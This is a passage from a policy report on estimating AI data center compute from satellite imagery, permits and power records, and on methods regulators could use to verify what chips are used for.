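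Old buildings could also get new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Omaha's first building had about 40,000 H100e when it opened in 2024, and expects a fifth building with the same power to add about 400,000 in 2028. If Google put 2028 chips into the first building, its compute could rise tenfold while its roof and cooling towers looked the same. Broadcom's invoices wouldn't show which building the new chips went to.

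### Checking what companies announce

Some researchers have doubted that satellite pictures are much use for tracking compute. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that it was difficult to learn the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from such pictures, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. Its study agrees that a satellite can't see chips, but argues that pictures are good for checking construction and for rough estimates of capacity. (The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this is a friendly assessment.)

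Heim and Pilz were right about the type of chip, as Google's three sites show. They seem to have been too pessimistic about power, at least if researchers can combine pictures with permits and company statements. But even the best estimates are of capacity, and Epoch AI says a site's average electricity use is typically 60% to 80% of that.

The study's first case is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 its developer, Khazna Data Centers, announced that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 satellite image from the day before shows disturbed soil inside a marked perimeter, so the announcement was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else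 by "steel structures".

Khazna had also said that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months, so the original 15-month schedule was optimistic. An official who relied on press releases would have expected working chips in Ajman more than a year too early. This was a fairly easy case, though, because Khazna had publicized the project, the desert sky was usually clear, and exaggerated progress is much easier to detect than hidden progress.

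The second case is Colossus 1. Memphis's public utility had published an annotated satellite image showing one substation at the site that could supply 8 megawatts and a planned one that would supply 150. A later image showed a third substation about the size of the planned one, so the study inferred another 150 megawatts. The utility had in fact announced a second supply of 150 megawatts, although the planned substation ended up providing 142. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The study describes that range as consistent with the expected 300, but it is wide enough to be consistent with many other totals.

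Counting gas turbines had more practical effect. According to the study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus 1, but an aerial photograph taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center in spring 2025 showed 35, described in the study as a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it got approval for 15 permanent ones, and an October satellite image shows 12. Outsiders could catch the violation because the permit set a number and the turbines stood outdoors. A limit on the number of chips would be much harder to enforce this way.

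### Power records and heat

Power records are useful because a company can't run a large data center without dealing with a utility, a fuel supplier or an air pollution regulator. Even an integrated company usually needs an outside supply of electricity or gas.

Air permits are often the most detailed of these records. Nearly every data center has backup diesel generators, which need a permit because they pollute. The permit shows the number of generators and the power of each. A site with 50 generators of 3 megawatts each, for example, can keep up to 150 megawatts running in a blackout. Companies often buy enough generators to cover the whole site, so backup capacity used to be a good estimate of a site's total power. Epoch AI finds that this estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they use.

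Turbines that supply a site's main power also need permits, but those permits may be in a different state from the data center. xAI's Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but the company put gas turbines for it just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, describes the lines that carry electricity from the Southaven site to the data center. A researcher who searched only Tennessee's records would have missed the main power source of the world's largest AI data center.

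Utilities and grid operators also publish some figures, but these may describe planned rather than actual power use. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, was planning for 1,480 megawatts of demand from Microsoft in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI expects the two Fairwater buildings there to have only 737 megawatts of IT power by February 2027. Microsoft may have asked for power well before it needed it, or Epoch AI may be underestimating the site's capacity.

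Power equipment can also show that chips are temporarily idle. In September 2025, pictures of Colossus 1 showed that xAI had removed some chillers while its third substation still seemed unconnected. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* cut the site's estimated compute from 276,000 H100e to 209,000, then restored it in November, when the substation was due to be supplying power. Epoch AI was estimating how many chips the site could run, which for a few weeks was probably fewer than the number in the building. Its estimate for the fully working site was about right. When Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 in May 2026, it announced more than 220,000 GPUs and over 300 megawatts, and Epoch AI's records listed 230,000 GPUs and 340 megawatts.

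Thermal cameras may eventually show how hard a site is working. In late 2025, the British company SatVu released a picture from its first satellite and said that heat from the chillers and transformers showed which parts of an American data center were active. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* identifies the site as a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, and notes that the satellite's camera has since failed. Because other kinds of computing also produce heat, a thermal image alone does not show that a site is used for AI.

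SatVu launched a replacement thermal satellite in March 2026 that can pick out details about 3.5 meters across. That should be enough to see whether a large building or a row of chillers is warm, but not to identify a single small fan. Epoch AI also uses thermal video from drones at some sites. Reporting published by the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite pictures to show that a large data center in Pando, Uruguay, had created a heat island visible from space. Estimating how many megawatts a data center uses is harder than detecting its heat, because sunlight, wind and the type of cooling all affect how warm a roof looks.

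### Measuring a site in China

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was a better test of the method, because outsiders had fewer documents to work with and the US government can't order Huawei to provide the missing information. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined three groups of nearly identical three-story buildings. Two groups had many cooling towers, but the third had very few, so Cottier and Bye concluded that its buildings probably didn't contain powerful AI chips. A researcher who hadn't counted the towers might have assumed that every building was full of these chips.

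That left four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. The researchers looked at the fans to see whether the buildings were running. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves colored ghost images. The fans were turning at three buildings, and one of these also had what looked like water vapor above its cooling towers. The fourth building passed a completion check in September 2026, according to a local government notice, and Epoch AI expects it to open in December.

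Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings contain. It also uses a report that about 76% of the racks in the surrounding development zone were in use, which reduces 286 megawatts to about 216 for the four buildings, or 170 for the three already running. The resulting estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as about three-quarters of an H100, so the total is about 81,000 H100e.

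The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, which is proportionally wider than Epoch AI's range for any of the five American labs. The site could support one 90-day training run of 10^26 operations at the bottom of the range and four at the top. Someone checking an agreement that allowed Huawei 100,000 H100e could not tell whether Huawei was complying.

The researchers would have been much further off if they had guessed the wrong chips. Abilene gets about 1,240 H100e from each megawatt of IT power, while Horinger gets fewer than 480. If outsiders had assumed Horinger held smuggled Nvidia chips like those at Abilene, they would have estimated about 210,000 H100e. Conversely, a Chinese company could hide a large cluster of smuggled chips in a building that outsiders assumed held Huawei chips.

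Cottier and Bye checked their answer against chip production. They calculate that the site had used about 11% of the 910C chips sold early enough to be running by August, a plausible share for Huawei's flagship data center. But the check would not reveal an error of 30%, and it relies on the same sales estimates as the answer.

### What outsiders miss

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The share was about 15% in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% in September 2026. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much compute the sites have or how many purchased chips are running yet.

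The other half isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI has concentrated on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and a government with more staff could add many others. SemiAnalysis sells data on more than 5,000 data centers outside China, though many of these do ordinary computing. Small sites are a difficulty, however. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the usual threshold for inclusion as about 100 megawatts at full size, but a much smaller data center can still matter. The 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would take about 45 megawatts at the rate Epoch AI uses for Colossus 1. About 13,000 GB200 processors could do the same work with about 27 megawatts.

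A 27-megawatt data center might fit in an existing industrial building and attract very little attention. It would still cost about $1 billion, mostly for servers and networking, by Epoch AI's usual estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. A developer would therefore find it easier to hide the building from satellites than the purchase from suppliers.

Some owners also make their sites hard to measure without meaning to. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. This is a serious gap because Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, and one of these data centers can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. In some places, cloud cover also blocks the view of ordinary satellite cameras.

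Outside the United States, permits are often unavailable, which makes it hard to tell how large a site will become. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The country's biggest data center tenant doesn't file American annual reports, several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares, and most of the original documents are in Chinese. SemiAnalysis has still identified more than 1,000 facilities there, which suggests that patient researchers can learn a good deal even without permits and filings.

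Integration affects how well outsiders can find and measure a data center, though less than it affects how well they can see the division of chips inside a company. At Abilene, Epoch AI could compare statements from Crusoe, Oracle, OpenAI and one of the building contractors. For Omaha, it lists only a draft air permit. Google built that site for itself, so no separate landlord, tenant or chip owner had reason to mention it to investors. Elon Musk, by contrast, has posted figures for both Memphis sites.

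Pictures are least helpful for identifying the tenant, which companies often keep secret. Epoch AI marks DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative". Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists the chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, about 123,000 H100e, as only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. An American regulator could find out who uses the Omaha site by asking Google, but it would still need a way to check what the chips there were computing.

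## Can a regulator tell what the chips are being used for?

Google's Omaha data center has about 199,000 H100e. Google could use them to run Gemini for its users, run hundreds of small experiments, or train one new model, which would pass 10^26 operations in about two weeks. The buildings and cooling towers would look the same in each case, and electricity use would do little to distinguish them. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) models a typical day at an AI data center, with average power use at 98.68% of the day's peak for training and 92.28% for inference (running a finished model).

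Training and inference are hard to tell apart because both consist of the same basic arithmetic (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). The main difference is that the thousands of chips in a large training run keep exchanging results, while inference needs only small groups of chips, with each group answering separate requests. A regulator can look for signs of that difference, or ask the owner what the chips are doing and check the answer.

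### Five kinds of check

The table lists the methods roughly from least to most intrusive. The estimates in years are from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024), who assume that rival governments would be checking each other. A regulator overseeing domestic companies could probably accept less security.

| Method | What it shows | What the owner must provide | Readiness | Trade secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
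| Declared work and log audits | What the owner says each chip did, and whether the totals add up | Job logs, chip-hours, billing records | Usable now | Few from totals, nearly all if inspectors read code |
| Power and network patterns | Whether training seems to be under way | Access for meters, and sometimes a supervised recording session | Under 2 years for power signatures; so far only small tests and simulations | Few from the readings, more from the recording session |
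| Recomputing samples | Whether declared work really took place | Code, data, settings and saved copies of the model | 1 to 5 years | Nearly all, unless a secure facility protects them |
| Limited links between chips | That a group of chips can't join a large run | Changes to the network, inspections, cameras | Under 1 year | Very few |
| Safeguards in the hardware | Operations performed, or compliance with a set rule | New chips or added devices | 2 to 5 years | Few if the safeguard is secure |

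### Declared work and logs

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are networked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now, but notes that they miss computing a company does on its own premises. At an integrated firm, that could be most of the computing a regulator wants to know about. Google, for example, would have to give inspectors its internal job logs as well as its customers' bills.

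An auditor can rule out a forbidden run without accounting for every chip-hour, by showing that too few unexplained hours remain for it. Researchers call this compute accounting. Suppose a site has 50,000 H100s, which provide 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million. If the auditor can confirm that the owner used just over 38 million chip-hours for other work, too few were left for the run.

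Even an honest company's declared computation may not match what its chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so in Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer might declare a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

Software can also sort jobs by type. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips were. The chips' owners were cooperating, and 95% accuracy would still mean about 500 mistakes in 10,000 jobs, so people would have to review the important cases.

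The most revealing audit is to read the code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a rule under which developers would submit their training code to inspectors, who would also review the training data. Such an audit needs no new technology, but it would show inspectors most of what makes one lab's models better than another's.

### Power and network patterns

During a large training run, the chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested software that tracks the cycle as its speed changes. When the operator did not try to disguise the training, the software detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

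The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a monthly bill is not detailed enough. A false-alarm rate of 1% means about three false alarms a day. Combining each day's readings reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The main weakness is that all the data were simulated. The model of training draws on published measurements, but nobody has compared the model of inference with a real data center.

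In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used measurements from a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. Software learned the current patterns of approved work, including generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle, and then flagged readings that didn't match. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work.

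This approach needs no examples of forbidden work, but inspectors have to make the reference recordings on the owner's chips and be sure of what is running at the time. They would probably need to see the code briefly, and again whenever the work changed a lot. If 100,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to combine the signals, and a test on one chip with a very small model can't show how well that would work.

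Network traffic could provide a separate check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a timestamp and a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data center. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, which inspectors can compare but can't read. If the owner later presented its declared work, inspectors could test whether it matched the recorded traffic. So far, the device exists only as an outline.

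### Recomputing a sample

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. An inspector can pick two consecutive checkpoints, repeat the declared steps from the first with the same data and settings, and check whether the result matches the second. The match won't always be exact, because different hardware can round numbers slightly differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts small numerical differences when it recomputes blocks of training or inference.

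With sampling, this takes fairly little compute. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 operations would take about 325 H100s for 90 days. If 5% of the declared segments were false, an inspector who chose 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

But recomputing shows only that the declared work happened, not that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors also need an independent measure of how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing could be hidden, but that also recomputing declared work could reduce that amount to about 6% of capacity in the best case.

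The inspector's computers need the code, data and model weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers therefore propose a data center that both sides trust, which would report only whether the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists building such data centers among the tasks that still need work. Building one should be easier within one country, where a company would have to trust only its own government's inspectors, than between two rival states, which would both have to trust the same machines.

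### Limiting the links

Inspectors can make sure that chips can't be used for large training runs, even without finding out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into pods of about 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. A pod could still serve users but couldn't usefully take part in such a run.

A pod of chips has to send far more data when it helps train a model than when it serves users. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, and the pod must send one two-byte number for each parameter at every update. Each update is then 2 terabytes. The same pod serving users might produce 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, which is less than half a megabyte. A link limited to 1 megabyte a second could easily carry that text, but it would take 23 days to send a single training update. A pod of 128 H100s working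 alone would need more than 60 years to perform 10^26 operations.

Inspectors could enforce these limits with networking equipment, visits and cameras, without seeing any code, so the limits are among the most attractive methods for chips that only serve users. They would inconvenience services that send a lot of images or video, and they don't suit chips meant for permitted large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart also warn that new training methods may need less communication, which would make the limits less effective.

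### Safeguards in the hardware

Hardware safeguards could provide the most detail. In a design called FlexHEG, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitors what goes in and out of the chip. It could count operations, compare the chip's memory with a declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. Ideally, a regulator would learn only whether the owner had followed a rule, but the owner would have to trust the device not to leak anything else.

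*Hardware-Level Governance* compares this with two other designs. One would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The other would use counters already in H100s that measure operations and data traffic. Nvidia built the counters for debugging, so their readings are weak evidence if the chip's owner is dishonest, but the paper suggests they could be enough for domestic oversight of cooperative companies in the near term.

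None of this would arrive quickly. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) says that mechanisms for enforcing rules inside chips are still mostly policy proposals, not designs engineers could build. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that full safeguards would mainly go into new chips, while older ones would run for years with few or no guarantees. But if the world's stock of compute kept tripling each year, the older chips would make up only a ninth of it within two years.

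### What could a regulator use now?

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify how companies or countries use large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues conclude that the technical methods need substantial research before a government could rely on them against a determined cheat, but that the methods involving people could start much sooner.

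Whistleblowers could be especially useful inside an integrated firm such as Google, whose engineers can see jobs that no outside company has a record of. But nobody knows how often they would speak up, since that depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and Thiergart emphasize that inspectors who can visit sites and read code can also make up for a lack of verification technology. A government could therefore start checking fairly soon, but firms would have to reveal much more confidential information than they might need to in five years.

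### Why training totals tell a regulator less than they did

Even an exact count of training operations would miss much of what a lab does. Only about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and development, a smaller share than in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. If that was also true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

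Reinforcement learning has made it harder to distinguish training from inference. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as the initial training. Much of that compute goes into generating attempts, which is inference. California's law counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, but an auditor who sees chips generating text still has to find out whether users are reading it or the developer is training on it.

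A finished model can also improve its answers by computing for longer. Suppose one answer takes 10^15 operations, or about 2.5 seconds on one H100. If the company has the model try 1,000 times and picks the best result, the answer takes about 42 minutes of chip time and may be much better, but the model's total training compute hasn't changed. Ansari finds that the main threshold rules don't cover inference, which is the running of a finished model. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 ways of overseeing inference that Ansari examined, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates.

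Better algorithms gradually undermine any fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, in line with common estimates, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, takes even less compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter model that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model, R1. In DeepSeek's tests, the smaller model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. The fine-tuning probably took less than 10^22 operations, although the model's earlier training had taken far more.

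Finally, a training run no longer has to take place at a single site. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated network linking its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they could work on the same training job. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to spread out, because distant computers can generate attempts at a task and send back mostly text. Prime Intellect, a small American company, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025 with computers around the world.

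Legal thresholds still apply to a run spread over several buildings, because they count all of its operations regardless of location. But an inspector who checks one building at a time could miss such a run. Scher and Thiergart worry about clusters as small as 5,000 chips. Seven clusters of that size, if they used H100s and worked together without much loss of speed, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 90 days.

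### Is one giant fleet easier to check than many small ones?

Concentrated chip buying makes it easier in some ways for a regulator to tell what the chips are being used for. If Microsoft trains a model across sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, a regulator can get the logs for both from one company. A hyperscaler also buys large numbers of the same chip, so inspectors could use the same meters and procedures at many of its sites.

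Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements and reach a similar conclusion. Inspectors can keep monitoring known facilities even if the threshold for a dangerous run falls, although the cost goes up. Finding hidden facilities becomes impractical much sooner. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. Concentrated ownership helps because it leaves fewer chips to look for. (Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether a method is technically feasible, not whether companies or governments would accept it.)

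A training run can be hard to identify in a giant fleet because it may use only a very small share of the fleet's capacity. The table compares the share that a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would use at Google, which had roughly 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and at a small cloud company with 50,000 H100s.

| | Small cloud company | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours available in 90 days | 108 million | 7.3 billion |
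| Share of the fleet that one run needs | 65% | 1% |
| Share of chip-hours an auditor must confirm to rule out a run | 35% | 99% |
| Runs that would fit into an error of 6% | None | 6 |

Ordinary changes in demand at Google could be bigger than the run. If half of Google's running chips served users, and their activity varied as much as the power use that *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* models, about 130,000 H100e would be idle on average, enough for four runs. Even a run the size of Grok 4's would take only about 5% of Google's running chips.

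A regulator would learn very little from using a power meter to detect training at a Google site, because DeepMind is presumably always training something. The regulator would need to know which run it was and how large, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show either.

Auditors would have to confirm 99% of the chip-hours at Google to rule out a run there. If 68 companies with 50,000 chips each owned Google's running chips instead, auditors would have to confirm only 35% at each company. Spreading out ownership would make auditing easier by this measure, provided the companies couldn't combine their chips for one run. But auditors would have to learn how 68 companies keep their logs and persuade each one to cooperate.

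Google could get some of the same benefit by putting half its running chips behind limited links and using them only to serve users. Inspectors could then rule out large training runs on those chips without reading any code. That would leave about 1.7 million H100e to check in detail, and a single run would still need only 2% of those. Google would also no longer be able to move chips quickly from search to DeepMind, which is probably one of the main reasons to run such a large mixed fleet.
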